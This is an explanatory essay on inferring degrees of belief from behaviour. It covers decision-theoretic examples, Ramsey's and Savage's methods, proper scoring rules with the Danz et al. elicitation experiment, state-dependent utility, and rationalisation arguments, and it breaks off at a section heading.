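# Inferring Credences from Behaviour: Rationalisation Arguments and Bayesian Models of Belief

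## What is a credence, and what does inferring one involve?

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually given as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who is 70 per cent confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and, more recently, researchers who study language models all ascribe credences to agents, often by inferring them from what the agents do.

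A person is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is a loss of 1 to her, in whatever unit measures how much things matter to her, and getting wet is a loss of 5. The umbrella keeps her completely dry, so if she carries it she loses 1 whatever the weather.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | −1 | −1 |
| Leave it at home | −5 | 0 |

If her credence in rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 5p, because she loses 5 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. If she picks the option with the lower expected loss, she carries the umbrella when 5p is greater than 1, the loss from carrying it, which means p is above 0.2. An observer who knows both losses and sees her carry it can conclude that she acts as if her credence in rain is above 0.2. If she had an old coat on and would lose only 2 by getting wet, the condition would be 2p greater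 than 1, and the same act would imply a credence above 0.5.

The threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. Weather forecasters use the same rule in the opposite direction, from probability to action. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson advise a user whose precaution costs a tenth of the loss to act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1.

### What goes into the inference

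Inferring a credence from behaviour requires observing what an agent does and making assumptions about what it wants and how it chooses.

A single piece of behaviour usually gives only a bound on a credence. The umbrella-carrier's credence could be 0.21 or 0.99. Suppose she would refuse a heavier umbrella on the same morning, with a disutility of 2 for carrying it and 5 for getting wet. Then her credence must also be below 0.4, so it lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Her choices about umbrellas of other weights would narrow the range further. Measuring credences by bets relies on the same idea.

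An observer needs to know how much the walker values each outcome, not only the order in which she ranks them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a version of the umbrella case in which her credence in rain is 0.6. Suppose being dry without an umbrella is worth 10 to her, being dry with one is worth 5 and being wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella then averages 5 and leaving it averages 4, so she should take it. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, taking it averages 4 and leaving it averages 4.4, so she should leave it, even though she ranks the outcomes in the same order. An observer who sees her leave the umbrella and assumes the first set of values, when she has the second, will conclude that her credence in rain is below 0.5 rather than 0.6.

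The assumption about how she chooses matters just as much. Some people pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. The worst outcome with the umbrella is −1 and without it −5, so a maximin chooser carries it whenever she thinks rain possible at all. Her credence in rain might be 0.9 or 0.001, and the observer learns almost nothing about it from seeing her carry the umbrella. The online textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* rejects maximin as a general rule for how people ought to choose, because it ignores how likely the worst case is, but the observer needs to know how this person does choose. The two can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the standard theory, on which people choose by weighted averages, makes faulty predictions in many real-life situations.

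Every observer needs some such assumption. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Bermúdez's book of the same title, describes the assumption of rationality as "the link between behavior and mental states", because nobody has direct access to another agent's mental states.

### The basic terms

Credence is finer-grained than ordinary belief. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, Jackson gives the example that she believes both that she will go to the gym later and that the sun will rise tomorrow, but her credence is about 0.8 in the first and about 0.9999 in the second. A credence is also distinct from a hope or a fear, since a farmer can be 0.9 confident of a drought and dread it.

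A credence function assigns a credence to every proposition in some set. A full credence function also covers every logical combination of those propositions. For the two propositions "it will rain" and "it will be windy", a full credence function assigns credences to "wet and windy", "wet and still", "dry and windy", and "dry and still". These four credences determine the rest by addition. For instance, the credence in rain is the credence in "wet and windy" plus the credence in "wet and still".

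A set of credences is coherent if it follows the three rules of probability: credences lie between 0 and 1; a logically necessary proposition gets 1; and when two propositions can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the separate credences. Someone with a credence of 0.4 that a certain horse will win a race, 0.2 that its rival will, and 0.5 that one of the two will is incoherent, because the first two credences add up to 0.6. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats the first rule as little more than a convention about the scale, and the other two as substantive. Early writers on credence often took coherence for granted. According to Jackson, most epistemologists now accept that real people's credences can be incoherent, and can also be vague, with no exact value.

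Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. It covers everything the agent cares about, including other people's welfare, and need not correspond to money. The unit and the zero point are arbitrary, so multiplying both losses in the umbrella case by ten leaves the threshold at 0.2. Only the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes are meaningful. The two scales in the walker's case led to different recommendations because they differed in these relative sizes.

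The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that it will occur. If an act leads to outcome O₁ in state S₁, to O₂ in state S₂ and so on, then

EU(act) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + Cr(S₂) × U(O₂) + …

where Cr stands for credence and U for utility. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, you find a mushroom and are 0.8 confident that it is a delicious paddy straw; otherwise it is a deadly death cap. A good meal has utility +1, going hungry −1 and dying −100. Eating has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, and not eating has −1, so you leave it alone. An observer could easily misread this. With these utilities, eating beats going hungry only if your credence that the mushroom is safe exceeds about 0.98. Your refusal therefore shows only that your credence is below that figure, and it would be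 a mistake to infer that you think the mushroom is probably poisonous.

Bayes' rule states how a credence should change when evidence comes in. The new credence in a hypothesis H, after learning evidence E, is

Cr(H given E) = Cr(E given H) × Cr(H) ÷ Cr(E)

The starting credence, Cr(H), is called the prior. Suppose the umbrella-carrier's prior in rain is 0.1, and she thinks dark morning clouds precede 90 per cent of rainy days and 10 per cent of dry ones. Out of 100 days, she expects 10 to be rainy, 9 of them with dark clouds, and 90 to be dry, also 9 of them with dark clouds. Half of the 18 days with dark clouds are therefore rainy, so when she sees dark clouds, her credence in rain should rise from 0.1 to 0.5. With the original costs of 1 and 5, her behaviour should change too, since 0.1 is below the threshold of 0.2 and 0.5 is above it. A Bayesian model describes an agent as combining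 priors with evidence by Bayes' rule, and often as then choosing by some further rule.

### Real states or summaries of choice

Suppose an observer infers that the woman with the umbrella has a credence in rain above 0.2. Mentalists and behaviourists disagree about what this means. For mentalists, credences and utilities are real psychological states that help to cause behaviour. For behaviourists, they are a convenient summary of the agent's choices, or of the choices the agent would make. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, observes that philosophers typically take the mentalist view and economists the behaviourist one.

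The readings differ on what could make the announcement false. If the woman carries an umbrella every day out of habit and hasn't thought about the weather, a mentalist can say that the observer has ascribed to her a state that played no part in what she did. For a behaviourist, the announcement is true as long as her choices fit the pattern.

They also disagree about cases in which different ascriptions fit equally well. Compare someone whose credence in rain is 0.3 and for whom getting wet costs 5 with someone whose credence is 0.75 and for whom it costs 2. Leaving the umbrella has an average cost of 1.5 for both, so they make the same choice whatever the cost of carrying it. Suppose no other choice could distinguish the two descriptions either. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who defended what they called "mindless economics" in 2008, hold that theories with the same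 implications for choice are equivalent. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how ancient people lived. Dietrich and List treat beliefs and preferences like electrons, which nobody observes directly either, and see no reason to restrict the evidence to choices when verbal reports and physiological measurements might also be relevant.

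Some defenders of the behaviourist reading don't share the old behaviourist suspicion of the mind. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that people choose sometimes after long thought and sometimes on impulse, and that researchers have applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons. If utilities and probabilities only re-describe choices, one theory can cover all these choosers, whatever their psychology, so long as they are consistent. Thoma also doubts that ordinary choosers have attitudes as detailed as those a mentalist would have to ascribe to them. "She wanted coffee" is a good everyday explanation, but the preferences in a formal model are far more specific, such as a preference for drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when one isn't running late and there is enough left for one's flatmate.

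The line between the readings may not be sharp. Dietrich and List are functionalists, who identify a mental state by the role it plays. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that functionalist hypotheses amount to hypotheses about which inputs would lead to which outputs, and that sounds much like the behaviourist's original claim.

### Stored numbers, dispositions and levels of description

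A mentalist need not think that people have numbers in their heads. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares credence to mass. A lump of iron has no numbers in it, and we can write its mass as 2 kilograms or 2,000 grams, but it has that mass however we write it. So we must also distinguish between different ways in which an agent might come to act as if it had a certain credence.

One way an agent can have a credence is by explicit representation, where an internal state stands for a particular probability and the agent's other processes can read it. For example, a phone app might store 0.3 as the probability of rain and send an alert if the stored number is higher than 0.2. Changing the 0.3 to 0.1 would stop the alerts. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) similarly describes a credence-like representation as a proposition paired with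 a quantity that corresponds to a degree of confidence.

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions. Someone who reliably picks up an umbrella under dark clouds has a disposition that fits a credence in rain above 0.2, but she could have that disposition without any internal state that represents a probability.

An agent may also be able to compute an answer when needed. If you ask a friend how likely it is to rain both today and on her sister's birthday, she can give a figure in a few seconds, though she has probably never considered the question. Before you asked, she could work out that figure but had no mental state that represented it. Whether she already had the credence is disputed, and is part of the wider question of whether an agent must store its credences to have them. Philosophers have long favoured dispositional accounts, and Jackson notes that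 representational theories, though well developed for belief, have hardly been applied to credence.

The neuroscientist David Marr's *Vision* (1982) separates three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. In the case of the dark clouds, the problem is to judge the chance of rain from the look of the sky and to act on that judgement. One person might solve it by multiplying 0.1 by 0.9 and dividing by 0.18. Another might recall past cloudy mornings and count how many turned wet, and a third might have formed a habit, after getting soaked many times, of taking an umbrella whenever the sky is dark. The machinery is neurons in each case, though a computer could run the same procedures on silicon. All these people take umbrellas on the same mornings, so a Bayesian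 model that predicts those mornings fits them all at the level of the problem. To find out which procedure each person uses, an observer would need different evidence. He might, for example, tell them that today's dark cloud is smoke from a factory fire and see who still takes an umbrella.

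## How far can choices reveal degrees of belief?

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, imagined himself at a crossroads, fairly confident that one of the two roads was the right one. He would take that road but look out for someone to ask. If he saw a person half a mile away across the fields, he would go over only if the inconvenience of the detour was smaller than the loss he expected from carrying on without asking. The more confident he was, the shorter the detour he would accept, so the longest detour he would accept measures his confidence. Suppose arriving at the wrong place is 20 units worse for him than arriving at the right one, and the longest detour he would accept makes him 5 units worse off. If p is his credence that he is on the right road, then 5 = 20 × (1 − p), so p is 0.75. The calculation is the same as in the umbrella example, with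 asking the way as the precaution.

The calculation works only if the observer already knows the utilities. Ramsey showed how preferences alone could yield both the utilities and the credences. He had considered measuring a belief by the feeling of conviction, but objected that people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. He proposed to measure belief by its effects on action, much as physicists measured an electric current by how far it deflected a needle before they knew what a current was. To do this he had to assume that people choose whatever has the highest expected utility. He didn't think this was strictly true, and compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although physicists know it to be false.

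### Ramsey's method

The method begins with a proposition whose truth makes no difference to the person in itself, meaning that she values two possible worlds equally if they differ only in whether the proposition is true. "This coin will land heads" is a natural candidate. Ramsey called such propositions ethically neutral, though the term has nothing to do with morality.

The observer then checks that her credence in the proposition is 1/2. Suppose she prefers a concert to a film. He offers her a choice between two gambles: the concert if the coin lands heads and the film if it lands tails, or the film if it lands heads and the concert if it lands tails. If she thought heads more likely, she would prefer the first gamble. If she doesn't mind which gamble she gets, her credence in heads is 1/2.

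Neutrality matters because a prize can be worth more if the proposition is true. Instead of the coin, she might bet on a match that she thinks her team is equally likely to win or lose, with champagne and beer as the prizes. If champagne is a much bigger treat for her when she is celebrating, she will choose the bet that gives her champagne if her team wins and beer if it loses. An observer who overlooked this would conclude that she expects her team to win.

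The coin can now measure utilities. Call a weekend in Paris 100 and an evening at home 0. If she is indifferent between some prize for certain and a coin toss between Paris and home, that prize is worth 50, halfway between them. A prize that she finds as good as a toss between the 50-point prize and Paris is worth 75. Repeating the procedure gives 62.5, then 68.75, and so on, as close to any value as the observer likes. More generally, Ramsey defined the difference in value between A and B as equal to that between C and D when she is indifferent between these two gambles:

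- A if heads, D if tails
- B if heads, C if tails

With a credence of 1/2 in heads, indifference means that A + D = B + C, so A − B = C − D.

The last step gives her credence in any other proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Suppose she is indifferent between a prize worth 70 for certain and a gamble that gives her Paris if it rains and an evening at home if it doesn't. Then

70 = p × 100 + (1 − p) × 0

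so her credence in rain, p, is 0.7. In general, her credence is the value of the sure prize minus that of the worse outcome, divided by the value of the better outcome minus that of the worse one.

The ratio must be the same whatever the prizes. If a prize worth 40 replaces the evening at home, she should be indifferent between the new gamble and a sure prize worth 82, because (82 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) is also 0.7. If she settles on 76 instead, the ratio is 0.6 and no single credence fits both answers. A small mismatch may be noise in her choices, which experimenters can model statistically, but a large one means the method has failed for her. Ramsey accepted this, writing that a degree of belief is not a valid notion where the corresponding consistency condition is false.

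Ramsey used his axioms to derive the rules of probability, including a rule for the credence in one proposition, p, given another, q. He measured this conditional credence by a gamble on p that is void if q is false, and noted that such bets were common in the eighteenth century. He claimed little precision for the scheme, and thought that working out its logic in full would be like calculating a result to seven decimal places when it is valid only to two. The scheme is also impractical, because its prizes are entire courses of the world, and Ramsey remarked that an observer would need "the power of the Almighty" to offer them.

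### De Finetti's prices and Savage's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed a shorter method in the 1930s. He asked a person to name a price, as a fraction of one unit of money, for a ticket that pays one unit if a given event happens. An opponent then decides whether she must buy or sell tickets at that price, and how many. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.7. If she names 0.8, the opponent can make her buy tickets that she thinks are worth only 0.7. If she names 0.6, the opponent can make her sell them for less than she thinks they are worth. She expects to lose nothing, whichever way the opponent decides, only if she names 0.7.

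De Finetti's method needs only one question, while Ramsey's needs a long series, but it treats money as if it were utility. It also gives a reason why credences should be coherent. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows that the racegoer with credences of 0.4 and 0.2 in two rival horses, but only 0.5 in the pair, will pay a total of 0.60 for separate tickets on the two horses and sell a ticket on the pair for 0.50. The payouts cancel, so she loses 0.10 whichever horse wins. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The Dutch book theorem states that anyone whose credences break the rules of probability, and who bets at the odds those credences give, will accept a Dutch book.

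Leonard Savage, an American statistician, offered a more general theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He described the world by its possible states, such as rain and dry weather, and treated an act as a list of the outcomes that it would lead to in each state. His theorem assumes that a person can rank all such acts consistently, including acts that nobody could really offer her, and that she isn't indifferent between all of them. Its other main assumptions are these:

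- If two acts have the same outcome in dry weather, her choice between them depends only on their outcomes in rain. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- She ranks the outcomes in the same order whatever the state.
- If she would rather win a prize on rain than on snow, she would rather do so for any other prize worth having.
- She can divide the possibilities so finely, for example by imagining a very long series of coin tosses, that no one of them matters much to her choices.

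Anyone who meets these conditions ranks acts as if by their expected utility. Exactly one credence function fits her preferences when each outcome has the same utility in every state. Her utilities are fixed apart from their unit and zero point.

Savage obtained credences before utilities, the reverse of Ramsey's order. Suppose a person can bet either on rain or on a wheel with 100 equal segments, and the prize is the same. She chooses rain when the wheel has 69 winning segments, but the wheel when it has 71. If she regards the segments as equally likely, her credence in rain is between 0.69 and 0.71. The observer doesn't need to know how much she wants the prize, because it is the same for both bets.

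Many people violate Savage's conditions. In an example Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies a higher credence in red than in black. The second implies a higher credence in black than in red, since yellow wins in both bets. No credence function fits both choices, yet people often stand by them after hearing the argument. Even for people who do satisfy the conditions, satisfying them leaves open whether choosing as if one had certain credences amounts to having them.

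### Bets for money

Suppose someone is indifferent between 49 dollars for certain and a bet that pays 100 dollars if p is true and nothing otherwise. If her utility is proportional to money, her credence in p is 0.49. But most people value each extra dollar less the more they have. If her utility is the square root of the dollars she wins, the sure sum is worth 7 and the prize is worth 10, so her credence is 7/10, or 0.7. The same choice could therefore mean that she thinks p slightly less likely than not or that she is fairly confident of it, depending on how she values money.

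A refusal can mislead in the same way. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a person who owns £1 and values wealth by its logarithm, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century. She can pay 40p for a bet that returns £1 if it rains, and her credence in rain is 1/2. Buying the bet would leave her with £1.60 or £0.60, and the average of their logarithms is slightly below the logarithm of £1. She should therefore refuse, even though the bet returns 50p on average. An observer who assumed that her utility was linear in money would wrongly infer that her credence in rain is below 0.4.

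To avoid the mistake, the observer can find out how she values money by offering her bets on a coin. Someone whose utility is the square root of the amount of money would accept as little as 25 dollars instead of a coin toss for 100 dollars, because the toss has an expected utility of 5, half the square root of 100, and 5 is the square root of 25. Someone whose utility is proportional to money would want at least 50. The observer could also ask her to compare the bet on p with a bet on the wheel for the same 100 dollars, as in Savage's method. She should find the two bets equally attractive at 49 winning segments if her credence in p is 0.49, and at 70 if it is 0.7.

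Small stakes also help, because the value of a dollar hardly changes when someone wins or loses only a few. But Ramsey noted that people can't be bothered to think carefully about such small sums. He also noted that some people enjoy the excitement of a bet and others dislike it, so the odds they accept partly reflect their taste for gambling.

Offering someone a bet can also change the belief an observer wants to measure. If a stranger at a racecourse offers generous odds on a horse, a sensible person wonders what the stranger knows. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a starker case, in which someone is quite confident that he will buy no bets today. He would still be foolish to pay even 10p for a ticket that returns £1 if he buys none, because buying the ticket makes him lose. Eriksson and Rabinowicz, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*,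 treat this as a fundamental objection to identifying credences with betting odds. A person's odds on a proposition depend on how likely she thinks it would be if she were to bet on it, which can differ from how likely she thinks it is. Setting the stakes in utility instead of money would not remove the difference.

### Why a quadratic score rewards honesty

Economists often ask people for a probability and pay them by a formula that makes honesty the best policy. A formula of this kind is called a proper scoring rule. The best-known is the quadratic scoring rule, which meteorologists use in a slightly different form to grade forecasts. If a person reports a probability q for an event, her payment is

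1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens, and 1 − q² if it doesn't.

Let her credence be p. Her expected payment is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − q²]

which simplifies to

1 − p + p² − (q − p)².

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p and reduces her payment otherwise. If she wants the highest expected payment, she should report exactly what she believes.

The last term also makes the incentive weak near the true credence, since a report that is off by 0.1 costs only 0.01 of the maximum payment. The argument again requires utility to be linear in money. Someone with square-root utility and a credence of 0.8 would do best to report about 0.74, because the lower report pays her more if she is wrong, when an extra dollar matters most to her.

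The binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui introduced in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), gets round this by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. In the usual version, the two quadratic formulas give the probability of winning, say, 8 dollars. If W is her overall chance of winning, her expected utility is

U(0) + W × [U(8) − U(0)].

Whatever the shape of her utility curve for money, her expected utility is highest when W, her overall chance of the prize, is highest. This happens when she reports her credence. A person who doesn't maximise expected utility will also report honestly, as long as she wants the best overall chance of the prize.

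### How people respond to the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule in a case where the right report was known. They recruited about 60 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh for each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, the computer picked a red or blue urn at random. Participants saw the chance of red on the screen, which was 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8, and had to report how likely it was that the computer had picked red. The right report was therefore the number on the screen. Their chance of winning 8 dollars depended on their report, and the instructions in every version stated that the most accurate guess gives the best chance of winning.

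The versions differed in what participants learned about the payment. In the main version, the screen showed, for each possible report, the chance of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue. Another version added a calculator for the overall chance. A third described the payment procedure without figures, and a fourth gave neither the figures nor the procedure. Danz and colleagues counted a report as false if it differed at all from the stated chance.

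| What participants learned about the payment | False reports, all stated chances | False reports, stated chances other than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Procedure in words only | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

People who saw the incentives in detail were about twice as likely to misreport as people who didn't, and their errors averaged about 17 percentage points. Their reports also tended to move towards 0.5. When the stated chance was not 0.5, 28.3 per cent of reports in the main version fell between that chance and 0.5, against 5.8 per cent when participants knew only that accuracy pays best.

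The payoffs may explain the false reports. Suppose the chance of red is 0.8. An honest report has a 96 per cent chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36 per cent chance if it is blue. A report of 0.7 changes these to 91 and 51 per cent. Giving up 5 points in one case to gain 15 in the other looks attractive, even though it lowers the overall chance of winning from 84 to 83 per cent. A report of 0.5 has a 75 per cent chance of winning whichever urn it is, and several participants later gave this as their reason for choosing it. People may also find it hard to combine the two figures, since the calculator reduced false reports on chances other than 0.5, though the reduction was only marginally significant. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict who misreported.

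Two further tests support this explanation. Another group began without the figures but saw after each round the chance of winning that their reports had given them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two. Danz and colleagues also asked 162 people to choose directly among eleven pairs of winning chances, with no mention of beliefs. When red had a chance of 0.2, about half chose a pair closer to the centre than the best one. The distortion therefore seems to come from how people respond to the payoffs, not from confusion about what the experimenters wanted them to report.

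The same pattern appeared when the answer was not on the screen and participants had to form a belief, either by working out a probability from balls drawn from the urn or by judging their own abilities. To test the latter, Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study in which men were more confident than women of winning a contest in adding numbers. Among participants who didn't see the payment figures, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women of similar performance did. Among those who saw the figures, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The participants' true credences are unknown, but the urn results and the match with the original study make it likely that showing the figures hid a real difference in confidence.

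*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards the centre, but it reanalyses the original data rather than running a new experiment. Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions with simpler payments, such as whether a person's credence is above 0.3, and they doubt that people have exact credences for a finer method to find. The answer to such a question only puts a bound on the person's credence, as a single choice about an umbrella does.

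### When the value of a prize depends on the state

A woman with no dependants turns down cheap life insurance, probably because she has no use for a payout after her death. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her whether she lives or dies will infer that she is almost certain she'll survive the year. Her utility is state-dependent, meaning that the value of an outcome to her depends on which state of the world obtains.

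Because of state-dependence, no number of bets is enough on its own to infer a credence. For example, two people might bet small sums on the weather. An office worker has a credence of 0.5 in rain and values a dollar equally in all weathers. A street seller of umbrellas has a credence of 0.8 in rain, but he earns so little on dry days that a dollar is worth four times as much to him then as on rainy days. Both would therefore accept the same small bets on rain, despite their different credences.

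| | Credence in rain | Value of a dollar in rain | Value of a dollar when dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Umbrella seller | 0.8 | 1 | 4 |

For a bet that pays x dollars if it rains and y dollars if it stays dry, the office worker's expected utility is 0.5x + 0.5y. The umbrella seller's is 0.8x + 0.2 × 4y, or 0.8x + 0.8y. Both prefer whichever bet has the larger total of x and y, so they always make the same choice. Their bets depend only on credence multiplied by the value of a dollar, so any credence strictly between 0 and 1 would fit their choices if the values compensated for it. For example, someone with a credence of 0.1 in rain would bet the same way if a dollar were worth nine times as much to her in the rain.

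A scoring rule would not distinguish them either. If the umbrella seller is paid by the quadratic rule, his best report is 0.5, because he cares four times as much about his payment on dry days. Paying him in chances of a cash prize makes no difference, since the prize is also worth four times as much to him when it is dry.

These bets don't violate Savage's conditions, and applying his theorem to them gives both people a credence of 0.5. This is the only credence that fits if a dollar has the same value in every state, but the umbrella seller's preferences don't reveal that this assumption is false for him. Savage's requirement that people rank outcomes in the same order in every state doesn't rule out the seller, because he prefers more money to less whatever the weather, and only the strength of that preference varies.

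Even an observer who insists that values are constant across outcomes has to decide which prizes have constant value. The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point in 1990 with an example about currencies. In a simpler version, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 200 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between winning 100 yen if the rate is 100 and winning 100 yen if it is 200. An observer who takes the value of a yen to be the same in both cases infers that her credence in each rate is 1/2. But 100 yen is a dollar at the lower rate and 50 cents at the higher one. If a second observer takes the value of a dollar to be constant instead, he infers a credence of 1/3 in the 100-yen rate. The two observers see the same preferences but disagree about her credences because they chose different units.

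### The Jeffrey–Bolker theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out a different decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), drawing on mathematics by Ethan Bolker. It does without gambles and imaginary acts. A person simply ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by her credences. For two propositions A and B that can't both be true,

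U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)]

where P stands for her credence. The theory is closer to ordinary preferences than Savage's, but it determines credences less tightly. If P and U fit her ranking, so do

P′ = P(cU + d)

U′ = (aU + b) ÷ (cU + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc is greater than 0, so that the new utilities keep the old order.
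- cU + d is greater than 0 for every proposition with a credence above 0, so that no credence becomes zero or negative.
- cU + d equals 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new credences add up to 1.

The new pair works because multiplying P′ by U′ cancels the denominator and leaves P(aU + b). Adding these products for A and B and dividing by the sum of their new credences gives (aU + b) ÷ (cU + d), where U is the old utility of "A or B". The new utilities are therefore averages under the new credences, just as the old ones were under the old credences, and both rank every proposition in the same order.

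Suppose a gardener wants rain and has a credence of 0.5 in it. Rain has a utility of 1 and dry weather −1, so a proposition that is certain has a utility of 0, the average of the two. Now let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.4 and d = 1. All three conditions hold, because ad − bc is 1, cU + d is 1.4 for rain and 0.6 for dry weather, and cU + d is 1 for a proposition that is certain.

| | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
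| Rain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 | 1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.71 |
| Dry weather | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | −1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ −1.67 |
| Rain or dry weather | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the new description, the gardener is more confident of rain and would mind dry weather more than she would enjoy the rain. Choosing c = −0.4 would make her credence in rain 0.3, so her preferences don't even show whether she thinks rain more likely than not.

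The range of credences that fit her choices narrows as the range of her utilities widens. If nothing matters to her more than the weather, c can be any number between −1 and 1, and her credence in rain can be anything between 0 and 1. If other propositions have utilities of 2 and −2, c must lie between −0.5 and 0.5 to keep every credence positive, which confines her credence in rain to between 0.25 and 0.75.

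### Assumptions that make the answer unique

If the gardener's utilities have no upper or lower limit, c must be 0 and, in Jeffrey's theory, only one credence function fits her ranking. But this assumption is hard to defend. No finite set of choices could show that someone's utilities are unlimited. Unlimited utilities also lead to the St. Petersburg puzzle, in which a coin is tossed until it lands tails and each head doubles the utility of the prize. The game has infinite expected utility, so she should give up any prize of finite utility to play it, although she will probably win very little.

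Inferences from bets usually assume that each prize has the same value in every state. This is reasonable when the prize is small and the person has no other interest in the event. The participants in Pittsburgh had no reason to value 8 dollars more highly if the urn was red. The assumption is much less reasonable for illness, unemployment or war, which change a person's need for money, and economists are often most interested in people's beliefs about such events. An observer can't tell from the bets alone whether the assumption holds.

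Another approach uses preferences between outcomes in different states. Suppose an observer tells the umbrella seller that a coin toss will determine the weather, with rain on heads and dry weather on tails, and asks whether he would rather receive a dollar on heads or on tails. He would choose tails, while the office worker would be indifferent, so their answers would distinguish them. Ramsey's theory allows such questions because its prizes are whole worlds, including their weather. But nobody can actually make this offer, so the observer has to rely on what people say they would choose.

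The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler developed theories based on such hypothetical preferences, partly with Karl Vind. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two of them. The system that Karni, Schmeidler and Vind published in 1983 depends on an arbitrary choice of an auxiliary probability, so it doesn't guarantee a unique credence. Karni and Schmeidler's 1981 system does. The credences it yields can differ from those of the standard method even when a person's actual preferences show no sign of state-dependence, as with the umbrella seller. The theory is good for a mentalist who accepts hypothetical answers as evidence of credences, but less useful to an economist who wants to rely on actual choices.

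Such an economist could instead adopt a rule for picking one credence function from those that fit. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler give a reason from economic theory for selecting one of several sets of probabilities that fit the same preferences equally well. Such a rule is enough for a behaviourist, but a mentalist will object that it could select the wrong credence function.

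The observer can also ask people to compare how confident they are in different propositions. The philosopher Jason Konek examines accounts of credence that start from such comparative beliefs instead of preferences. If the umbrella seller is more confident that it will rain than that the wheel will stop on one of its first 79 segments, but less confident than that it will stop on one of its first 81, his credence in rain is close to 0.8, whatever a dollar is worth to him. But the observer has to take his word for these comparisons. If the observer instead lets him choose between a bet on rain and a bet on the wheel, with the same prize for each, the seller will again take into account that he needs the money more on dry days.

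## Does the best rationalisation of behaviour settle what an agent believes?

The umbrella seller and the office worker make the same bets on rain, but an observer who knew more about them could still tell them apart. Suppose the observer learns that the seller has read a forecast of an 80 per cent chance of rain and can barely pay his rent after a run of dry days. The observer will then describe the seller as confident of rain and in greater need of money when it is dry, because that description makes the best sense of the seller's situation and behaviour together. Philosophers call this rationalisation, which means explaining what someone does by ascribing beliefs and desires that would make it reasonable.

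Some philosophers argue from rationalisation to the conclusion that people have credences. The constitutive version of the argument is about what having a credence consists in:

1. An agent has whatever beliefs and desires the best interpretation of it ascribes, given its behaviour and circumstances.
2. The best interpretation ascribes credences and utilities that give the agent's acts, for the most part, the highest expected utility of those open to it.
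3. For an ordinary person, one such interpretation is better than all its rivals.
4. So an ordinary person has the credences that this interpretation ascribes.

The explanatory version treats credences as a hypothesis about the agent:

1. The agent acts successfully in many different situations, including new ones.
2. The best available explanation is that it has certain credences and acts on them.
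3. If a hypothesis is the best available explanation of something, and a good one, that is a reason to believe it.
4. So there is reason to believe that the agent has those credences.

Premise 1 of the constitutive version is interpretationism. If it is true, an observer who has found the best interpretation can't be wrong about the agent's credences, because having those credences is just being best interpreted as having them. On the explanatory version, an observer could find the best available explanation and still be wrong, as a doctor can be after choosing the most likely diagnosis.

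### Karl and the principle of charity

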